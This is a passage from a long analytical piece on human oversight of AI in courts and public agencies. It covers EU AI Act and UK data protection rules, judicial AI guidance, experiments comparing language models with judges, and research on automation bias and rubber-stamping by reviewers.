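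Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For courts, it covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which could include a tool that drafts awards for an arbitrator. Other entries cover eligibility for public benefits, the examination of asylum and visa applications, and certain assessments of the risk that someone will offend.

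Recital 61 excludes from the high-risk category purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or helping staff communicate. Article 6(3) also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. A program that sorts incoming documents by type would probably qualify. A program that summarises the evidence for a judge is harder to classify, because it may leave out something important.

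The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their reliability. A risk score does this, so a vendor cannot take a listed risk score out of the high-risk category by describing it as preparation for the judge's decision.

Article 14 sets out what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

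- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

To interpret a bail score correctly, a reviewer must know, for example, that a score of 4 is a category, not a 40% chance of missing court. Being able to stop the system matters more for software that sends notices every night than for a drafting tool, which a judge can simply close. The duty on automation bias is the least demanding of the five, because a reviewer can be fully aware of the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation.

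The article leaves open whether the overseer should help make each decision, which Baum and Laux call constitutive involvement, or only correct the system's mistakes, which they call corrective involvement. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems. Courts and agencies may still choose to use two reviewers elsewhere, but as Uber discovered, a second signature adds little if nobody can show what either person examined.

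Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court or agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a serious risk. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, a court whose clerks enter the number of missed hearings controls that input, so it is at least partly responsible for a faulty record search.

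Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system on the list makes or assists decisions about them, with some exceptions for law enforcement. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An appeal can take longer than that, and without the logs a defence lawyer might be unable to establish what the judge saw on the screen. A court would do better to keep the logs until the time for any appeal has run out.

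Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft Act gave people no right to an explanation, but Article 86 of the final version includes one. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer what part a listed high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so it partly fills the gap left by the Amsterdam ruling.

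Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment in 2026 moved the start date for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the new date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court could therefore install a drafting tool in November 2027 and have almost three years before the oversight duties applied to it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such grace period. Putting the requirements into the contract when buying the tool is also cheaper than asking the vendor for a new interface in 2030.

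### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom still uses the concept of a solely automated decision, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed organisations to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter rules for sensitive data. A UK agency that makes such decisions without meaningful human involvement usually needs a working procedure for informing people and hearing their objections, whereas an EU agency would first need an exception.

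Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". These words come from the Act's rules for law enforcement, and the UK GDPR, which covers most other organisations, uses the same test. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If a police officer decides how to deal with a suspect by reading only a risk score, the profiling counts against a finding of meaningful involvement. It would count for less if the officer had also read the case file and spoken to the suspect.

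The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. An agency's arrangements could therefore become adequate or inadequate even if its reviewers do nothing differently.

When a law enforcement body takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person affected and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It can omit these safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This review is especially important because a suspect who does not know about the decision cannot point out mistakes, such as a record that belongs to somebody else.

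The data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules for most organisations on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) has chapters on what makes a decision "solely" automated, the safeguards, and people's rights. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance was apparently still not final in mid-November, when the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. For now, an agency can use the draft as a guide to the regulator's thinking, but should expect to revise its procedures. Police forces need the ICO's separate guide to law enforcement processing.

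### Rules that courts make for judges

Some of the rules that govern judges go further than data protection law, which was written mainly for companies and agencies. The judiciary's October 2026 position statement for England and Wales requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge remains fully accountable (reported in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Unlike the AI Act, this rule has no exemption for ancillary tasks, so if a program redacts names from a document for a judge's use, the judge has to check the redactions.

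How much work it takes to check an AI tool's output depends on the output. A judge can check a citation in a minute and compare a chronology with the documents in about an hour. Checking every word of a transcript of a five-hour hearing would mean listening to all five hours again, so the software would save very little time. The judiciary has examined in its pilots how much human checking the tools need, so more practical standards may follow.

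The statement also limits what judges may delegate. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. A judge who adopted a program's answer about which of two witnesses was more credible would therefore break the rule, even if the judge wrote every word of the judgment. Judges may use only approved tools, which must have web access disabled. This protects confidential material, but the tool cannot look up whether a case exists, so the judge needs another source to check that.

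Separate guidance from October 2025 stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). The parties therefore know whom to blame for an error, and judges have a motive to check, but this responsibility is not evidence that a particular judge did so.

In South Africa, Ingrid Opperman's remarks in *FJL v TGO* concern an acting judge who may not have checked AI output. The case was about whether two children should stay at a private school while their father sought permission to appeal, and all three judges agreed that they should. Because Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, her discussion of AI did not decide the case, and later courts may find it persuasive but are not bound by it. Milo nevertheless calls it the leading judicial discussion of delegation to AI in the common law world.

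Opperman's standard is that "a judgment must reflect the Judge's considered view". Milo links this to an earlier South African Constitutional Court ruling that a court must apply its own reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them. Milo thinks a judge can meet the standard while using AI for research, summaries, editing and possibly help with drafting, if the judge verifies the output. Opperman also referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council to investigate possible misconduct, so failing to check AI output may affect a judge's career as well as the judgment.

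Delegation is hard to prove. In *FJL v TGO* and in the Quebec arbitration case, suspicion arose because the text cited authorities that did not exist. If a judge signs an accurate AI draft without thinking about it, the judgment may show no sign of this. As AI tools invent fewer authorities, such evidence will become rarer even if judges delegate just as much. An agency's reviewers leave logs and files that a court can examine, but judges do not normally have to prove how they reached a decision, and requiring them to do so could threaten their independence.

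Wisconsin's highest court considered risk scores a decade earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a high-risk result from COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool. He argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the vendor kept the formula secret. He also objected that the tool relied on data about groups and took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the information about him that went into the score and that the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

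The court nevertheless restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge consider whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it must not be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge about the score's limits, including the secret formula, the reliance on group data, the lack of validation on Wisconsin's population and the concerns some studies had raised about its treatment of minority offenders.

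Requiring independent reasons is sensible, but it is a weak check on the score's influence. A judge who sentences more harshly because of a score can still cite the gravity of the offence and the offender's record, and may sincerely believe that these were decisive. The warnings are also weak, because they urge caution without indicating how far a particular score is likely to be wrong. The court in Loomis also accepted a degree of secrecy that would be hard to defend under the European ruling on trade secrets, which at least allows a regulator or court to examine what the vendor wants to hide.

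### A checklist for setting up a review

These rules differ in purpose and legal force, but they overlap enough to give a court or agency a working standard. The last column lists suggested evidence for answering a challenge like the Uber drivers', though no single law requires all of it.

| What the reviewer needs | Main legal basis | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Guidelines on GDPR Article 22; AI Act, Article 26 | A written rule that the reviewer can change the result without a manager's permission |
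| Competence | Guidelines on GDPR Article 22; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training records, and a test of whether reviewers can interpret sample outputs |
| Information | The Amsterdam Uber ruling; AI Act, Article 14 | The documents the reviewer opened, and the affected person's own account |
| Time | No explicit rule; the duty of support in AI Act, Article 26, comes closest | The number of cases per reviewer and the time spent on each |
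| Power to depart | AI Act, Article 14; the position statement for England and Wales | Overrides with their reasons, and confirmation that each one took effect |

An official may have the legal authority to reject a recommendation but little practical power to do so if the software offers no way to enter a different result, or if managers question every override but never an approval.

Time is the weakest of the five entries, because none of these rules sets a maximum caseload or a minimum number of minutes per file. A reviewer with two minutes per file cannot make much use of the other four. An agency has to work out the figure itself, for example by timing a few experienced officials as they decide similar cases from the full file.

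The rules also do not specify how often a reviewer should override the software. This is sensible, because a reviewer who never departs from an excellent tool may be doing the job well, and frequent overrides may only replace good recommendations with bad decisions. More surprisingly, none of the tests requires an agency to find out whether its reviewers make the decisions more accurate. The Amsterdam court had to decide whether Uber's staff had really taken part in closing the three accounts, not whether the drivers had committed fraud.

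## Choosing what the human does in each kind of legal decision

An agency that buys software to assess housing benefit claims can involve its staff in several ways. An official could decide every claim with the software's advice, check each refusal before it is sent, or hear claimants' appeals. Where the law permits, the agency could also let the software decide individual claims and have staff monitor only the overall results. The best choice depends on whether the agency wants a person to catch mistakes or to take responsibility for the decision.

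### Making a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux call human involvement *constitutive* when no decision takes effect without a human act (human in the loop), and *corrective* when a person can stop or change what the system does by default (human on the loop). They regard the move between the two as a change in kind, although it is just one more step on the ten-level scale of automation.

The human role can differ between steps of a single case. A visa office's software might sort applications into a fast and a slow queue without human approval, while an official has to sign every refusal. But a year in the slow queue may harm an applicant more than a quick refusal would, so the office has to choose a human role for each step that affects people.

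The timing of corrective work matters too. An official who checks refusals before they go out can stop a wrong one. A supervisor who reads a sample of last month's refusals can have the software fixed, but the claimants it wrongly refused gain nothing unless the agency reopens their claims. Baum and Laux also count as corrective the limits that people set in advance and revise with experience, such as a rule that the software may never refuse a claimant who reports a disability. Appeals are corrective as well, though they start only when someone objects.

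Baum and Laux classify human oversight, in the AI Act's sense, as corrective work. An official who must approve every file is part of the process that needs overseeing, so it is harder for them to keep a critical distance. Where one official has to both approve files and oversee the process, they suggest that someone else look for patterns across many cases and that the software flag where the official's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

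An agency that uses a person to catch errors can measure whether that works and drop the role if it does more harm than good. But if the aim is for a human being to take responsibility for sending someone to prison, only constitutive involvement achieves it, however accurate the software is.

### Reasons to want a human whatever the accuracy

Even if software made fewer mistakes than judges, people might still want a judge who gives reasons, answers for the decision, hears the person affected and can show mercy.

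A judge's reasons show the losing party why they lost and let a higher court check the decision. Paar (2026) argues that AI falls short at the core parts of judging, which are finding the facts, assessing them legally and giving reasons. Paar also argues that progress will not remove these shortcomings, because they are differences in kind between human and machine intelligence. But language models do write fluent legal reasons, so the objection has to be that the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. This may also be true of a judge's reasons.

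People can hold a judge to account, as when Ingrid Opperman referred the faulty ruling in *FJL v TGO* to a professional body, but nobody can discipline a program. The head of an agency can answer for its software. That is enough for a late-filing penalty that applies one rule to everyone, but it is much less satisfactory for a prison sentence, because the agency head never considered the prisoner's case.

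A hearing gives people the chance to explain why a general rule does not fit them. For example, two missed hearings raise an arrestee's risk score even if the arrestee was in intensive care on both dates. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging a data-driven rule: how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it can do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. They do not think that adding a human reviewer easily solves this, because people often review algorithmic output badly.

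The argument from mercy is that the law sometimes leads to a result that nobody should impose. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* defines conscience as the capacity to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and to find a legal way to avoid it. The article accepts that conscience rarely matters, but warns that a case that looks routine can suddenly require it. An eviction for two months' unpaid rent looks routine until the tenant explains that her husband has just died. This is a problem for any plan to send simple cases to software and hard ones to judges, because the software may sort the case before anyone has heard the tenant. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, also caution that dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators creates its own difficulties. At the least, a party needs a simple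 way to move a case from the automated track to a person.

Mercy also allows unequal treatment, which its defenders tend to overlook. A judge can bend the rules for a likeable tenant and refuse to do so for an unpleasant one in the same position.

### Arguments against a right to a human decision

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions and not by how it produces them. He proposes a contest between a program and perhaps ten average human judges. A panel of experts reads all the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, Volokh considers the program good enough for the job, even if the best judges are better.

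Volokh chooses persuasion as the criterion because legal questions often have no objective answer to check against. If an opinion has persuaded the experts, they believe its result is correct, so it would be odd for them to say its author is bad at judging. For questions of fact, he wants a different contest using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

Volokh would introduce AI judges in stages. A program would start by drafting opinions for a judge to review. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the program also persuaded the panel, it could become the judge, much as a law firm promotes a reliable associate to partner. One thorough evaluation would then replace checking every case. Volokh expects arbitration to be the testing ground, since the parties can consent to it, and thinks that AI judges in American courts would generally need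 constitutional authorisation. He hopes the benefits will include cheaper and faster justice and fewer decisions that depend on a litigant's looks, race or touching life story.

His proposal has two weak points. If judges almost never revise a program's drafts, it could mean that they have found the program reliable or that they have stopped reading carefully. The panel is a better safeguard, but an opinion that leaves out awkward evidence could still persuade its evaluators. To catch such omissions, they would need to read the record before the opinion, which would make the test far more expensive.

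Aziz Huq, another American law professor, argues against a general right to a human decision. He finds that none of four possible grounds justifies one: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that they harm third parties. He argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. For example, a risk score is well calibrated if about 30 of every 100 people it rates at a 30% risk of missing court do miss it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* says that he prefers improving machines to replacing them with humans, though he concedes that humans may do better at some decisions.

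On this view, even appeals to a human can increase errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of an automated grading system where the parents who object are mostly wealthy and their children deserved the low grades. If the human reviewers give way, more grades will be wrong. It concludes that review should focus on the tool's overall performance.

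Calibration is a good standard for risk scores, because researchers can compare predictions with what happened. It is much less help with a criminal sentence or a witness's credibility, because no later event shows whether the judge was right. A well-calibrated tool can also be badly wrong about one person, for instance because a clerk attached somebody else's record, and an average over many people won't show the error. An agency can reduce the bias towards confident complainants by keeping appeals and also reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Huq's argument succeeds against the claim that every automated decision needs a human, but it doesn't settle which decisions do.

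### Language models in the place of federal judges

Volokh could only imagine a program that writes judicial opinions. Two recent experiments have tested such programs on cases that other researchers had given to American judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or overturning the conviction. They also varied the defendant's character, making him either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

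GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of earlier ruling and defendant's character. Much like the students, it tended to follow the ruling, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The judges were influenced by the defendant's character, but the ruling had no measurable effect on them. When the defendant was sympathetic but the ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. That percentage is a rough estimate because there were so few judges in each combination.

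None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had apparently influenced them. This weakens the argument that people need a human judge to get sincere reasons. In about a tenth of cases, the judge gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one entered, perhaps because the judges had only an hour, whereas GPT-4o never did this.

In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the judge had to decide which state's law applied to a car crash that seriously injured a passenger. A court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. In the version set in Wyoming, a firm rule pointed to the state where the accident happened. In the version set in South Dakota, a looser standard pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the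 case, which the experiment treated as the state where both parties lived. The experiment again varied which party deserved more sympathy.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party did not significantly affect the judges' or the model's answers. Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models, including *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

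| Decision maker | Reasoning model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 92% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | n/a | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50% |

GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, probably because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

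The case for strict law-following is that elected legislators chose the Kansas cap, and that a passenger's compensation should not depend on which judge she gets. The judges applied Kansas law 31% of the time, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges were avoiding the cap because they thought it unjust.

Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules, can see the same figures as evidence of a defect in the models. On their view, a judge who finds a lawful way around a harsh cap keeps the law tolerable, and the models lack this ability. Prompting did not give GPT-4o the ability either. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, its answer mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. When they asked it to reason like a realist,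 it produced policy arguments for the same result as before.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and few people think that students make better judges. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the experiment cannot show whether experience on the bench teaches judges when to depart from a rule. It may equally teach them to trust their feelings about a defendant.

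The size of the gap is also open to dispute. Posner and Saran think that the South Dakota standard allows more than one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate judgement. But this can explain only part of the gap, because the judges also departed from Wyoming's firm rule. If the four versions of each state's case count equally, they followed that rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%.

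OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the table suggests that one model's results are a poor guide to the next model's. The newer models tended towards perfect compliance. A court choosing a tool would need to test the version it intends to buy, ideally on the kinds of disputes it hears.

Sentencing is a harder test because the law allows a range of answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats closeness to this average as a sign of accuracy, on the grounds that nobody knows the correct sentence. Consistency benefits defendants, but a program that gave every robber the average sentence for robbery would also score well on this measure while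 ignoring everything that makes one robbery worse than another.

All of these tests gave the model the facts in writing, so they are evidence about applying law to settled facts. They do not address Paar's doubts about whether AI can question a frightened witness or notice that a document is missing. Posner and Saran's own suggestion is suitably narrow. They suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that require applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges.

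### When adding a person improves the result

A judge working with a good program may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

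When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, looked more promising, though there were fewer experiments on them. These results are discouraging for the use of AI recommendations in court, but mildly encouraging for the use of drafting tools.

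A judge who outperforms a tool will not necessarily use it well. In the Dane County trial, the judge tended to do better than the risk score. Based on the pattern in the meta-analysis, combining the two should have improved decisions, but the recommendations brought no significant improvement. Direct evidence from courts remains limited, and in their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms are hard to make and have mixed results. The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate the reasoning models that did so well on the car crash case. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and human review tended to lower accuracy on tasks where the AI was better.

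In medicine, an AI system has outscored the kind of professionals who would review it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests step by step. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the system was right in 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and the internet, and in 22% without them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

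If one of these doctors had the final say over the system's diagnoses and replaced its answer at every disagreement, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. To improve accuracy, the doctor would have to override selectively, correcting more errors than they introduced. The published scores do not show whether doctors can do this, because doctors and the system were scored separately.

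EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has planned a study in a Boston hospital. Park also cites an objection from the American site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle such cases. Similarly, a legal tool that outperforms a new caseworker may not outperform a specialist tribunal.

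A weaker reviewer can still be useful for a narrower job. The generalist may be much better able than the system to notice that the blood test belongs to another patient. Similarly, a benefits officer who predicts fraud less accurately than the software can still confirm that the income on file is the claimant's. The agency should ask the officer to check the facts that the software uses but does not verify, and be wary of asking for a second opinion on the prediction itself.

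### Public acceptance and human-washing

An agency might also want a human reviewer because people think the process is fairer with one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. The participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. They considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. This gap disappeared when a human decided with the algorithm's recommendation, even when the human barely scrutinised the case.

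According to the abstract of an earlier version (Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics [ACLE], 2025), the researchers described some of the human reviews as thorough and others as brief, and even the brief ones were enough. In the final study, the effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals, so a court that looked only at the overall average would miss some people's continuing distrust.

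This insensitivity to effort is surprising given earlier work. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people preferred human judges more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted whether parties could speak or be understood by an AI judge. If people care about thoroughness, a brief review should not reassure them. Perhaps they assume that a human judge is thorough even when told otherwise. The same experiments showed that offering a hearing before an AI judge, or a decision that people could interpret, also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness. A court can therefore make an automated process seem fairer without adding a reviewer, using measures that are also of practical use to the parties.

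Chen and colleagues warn that their finding increases the risk of human-washing. For example, an agency might use software that wrongly refuses one disability claim in seven. When claimants complain, the agency has an official sign each refusal after a 30-second look. The error rate stays the same, but fewer claimants appeal because they now believe a person has considered their case. Since appeals were the agency's main way of learning about errors, the software may now go uncorrected for longer than if nobody had signed anything. The agency may not intend any of this, and may sincerely think the drop in complaints proves the reviews are working.

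Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, had reached a similar conclusion by surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have a say in whether to approve the plan. This standard is demanding for a small agency, but it would at least stop agencies from counting a reviewer's signature as a safeguard without evidence that the review works.

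### Matching roles to decisions

A person should make the decision where a mistake would do irreversible harm, where establishing the facts requires hearing from someone, or where the law leaves a real choice about what is just. Where the rule is fixed, the data are reliable and the agency can undo a mistake, corrective involvement usually achieves more for the same staff time, as long as someone also checks cases nobody has complained about. The matches in the table are judgements based on these criteria, and some countries' laws may require more human involvement.

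| Legal decision | What the human does | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Bail and sentencing | A judge decides, with AI as advice at most | Nobody can give back time in jail, and a person should answer for imposing it |
| Disputes over facts or credibility, including many asylum claims | A judge or official decides after hearing the person | The experiments with language models used written, settled facts |
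| A question of law on agreed facts | A judge decides and may compare the result with an AI draft | Recent models apply rules consistently, but departing from a harsh rule is a choice for someone accountable |
| A low-value contract dispute on documents alone | An arbitrator finalises an AI draft, or hears appeals if both sides have agreed to an AI decision | The parties can consent, and the loser can get money back |
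| Refusing a benefit or visa where the official has discretion | An official decides each refusal and hears the applicant's explanation | A wrong refusal can cause lasting hardship, and relevant circumstances may be missing from the data |
| Granting a benefit under fixed criteria | Software decides, and officials check a random sample | Delay harms claimants, and few people appeal against an award in their favour |
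| A fixed penalty for a late form | Software decides, and an official hears any excuse before payment is due | Comparing dates needs no judgement, but assessing an excuse does |
| A fraud score that predicts better than the officials do | Officials verify the underlying records and hear the claimant before any payment stops | A general power to second-guess the score may lower accuracy, but officials can find errors in its inputs |
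| Transcribing, searching and anonymising | Staff check samples, and a judge checks any passage that matters to the ruling | The tool decides nothing itself, but an error in a key passage could affect the result |

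## How review turns into rubber-stamping

A benefits official who has the authority to reject a recommendation, the training to understand it and the file to check it against can still be approving everything within a year. Errors are rare, checking is slow, officials must justify disagreeing, and they are blamed more for wrongly rejecting a recommendation than for wrongly accepting one. An official who responds sensibly to these conditions will check less and agree more, without being lazy or dishonest.

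### From full authority to approving everything

Suppose the agency's software is wrong about one refusal in 50, and an official needs ten minutes to check each refusal against the file. The official will spend more than eight hours, on average, to find one mistake. After each check that finds nothing, the official sees less need for the next one.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this loss of vigilance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not correct this, even in experts. They distinguish two kinds of error that people make with imperfect systems. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an official signs a refusal that the file contradicts. In an error of omission, a person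 misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An official who relies on the software to identify disabilities may overlook one this way.

Rejecting a recommendation also takes more work than accepting it. An official can accept with one click, but rejecting may mean finding the right document, working out the correct result and entering it by hand. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Requiring officials to replace any draft they reject may therefore discourage them from finding fault with it.

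Many agencies ask officials for a written reason when they depart from the software's recommendation, because the agencies want to detect arbitrary decisions and learn where the software fails. If approval needs no reason, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Five minutes of writing is manageable for one case, but an official with 60 cases a day doesn't have time to do it often.

Blame has a stronger effect. Suppose an official wants only to avoid blame and estimates that a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *A* be the blame for approving a wrong recommendation and *D* the blame for departing from a correct one. The official departs when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*A* + *D*). If the two kinds of blame are equal, the official departs whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If *D* is four times *A*, the official departs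 only when more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong, and so will sign a refusal that they are 70% sure is wrong.

*D* is usually larger because an official who wrongly departs from the system's recommendation has made a personal choice and left a written record of it, while one who approves a wrong refusal has followed the system like everyone else in the office. Following the system may not protect an official in a scandal. Green argues that human oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harm onto frontline staff. But a scandal is a remote risk for most officials, who are more likely to have to justify a decision to their supervisor.

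Managers can unintentionally make rubber-stamping permanent. If they see that officials agree with the software 99% of the time, they may conclude that the cases are easy and assign more files per day. Officials then have even less time to find the errors that would have lowered the agreement rate.

An official may approve a wrong recommendation because low vigilance made them miss the error, or because they noticed it but feared blame. Only the first case involves automation bias, but the records may look the same in both. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and there is even less reason to expect training to help an official who already knows that the recommendation is wrong.

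### The size of the effect in medicine

The clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice in cases whose correct answer they know. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review, *Automation bias*, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no software. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, high workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make automation bias more likely.

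Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens once reviewers have come to trust a tool. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
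|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm because it is measured against ratings made with correct suggestions, which may have raised the figures in the middle column, rather than against unaided reading. The error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a court would tolerate in a tool it had tested. That is no reason for reassurance, since vigilance theory suggests that rarer errors would be harder to catch.

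Workload may matter less than people assume. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing tasks with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Incorrect alerting led students to miss prescribing errors and act on false alarms. In the simple tasks, about two thirds acted on a false alarm. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not make the bias worse. A single session cannot reproduce the fatigue of a year in a busy office, but the results suggest that smaller caseloads alone would not fully solve the problem.

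The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are. Evidence from public agencies shows how much accountability can matter.

### Poland's job centres

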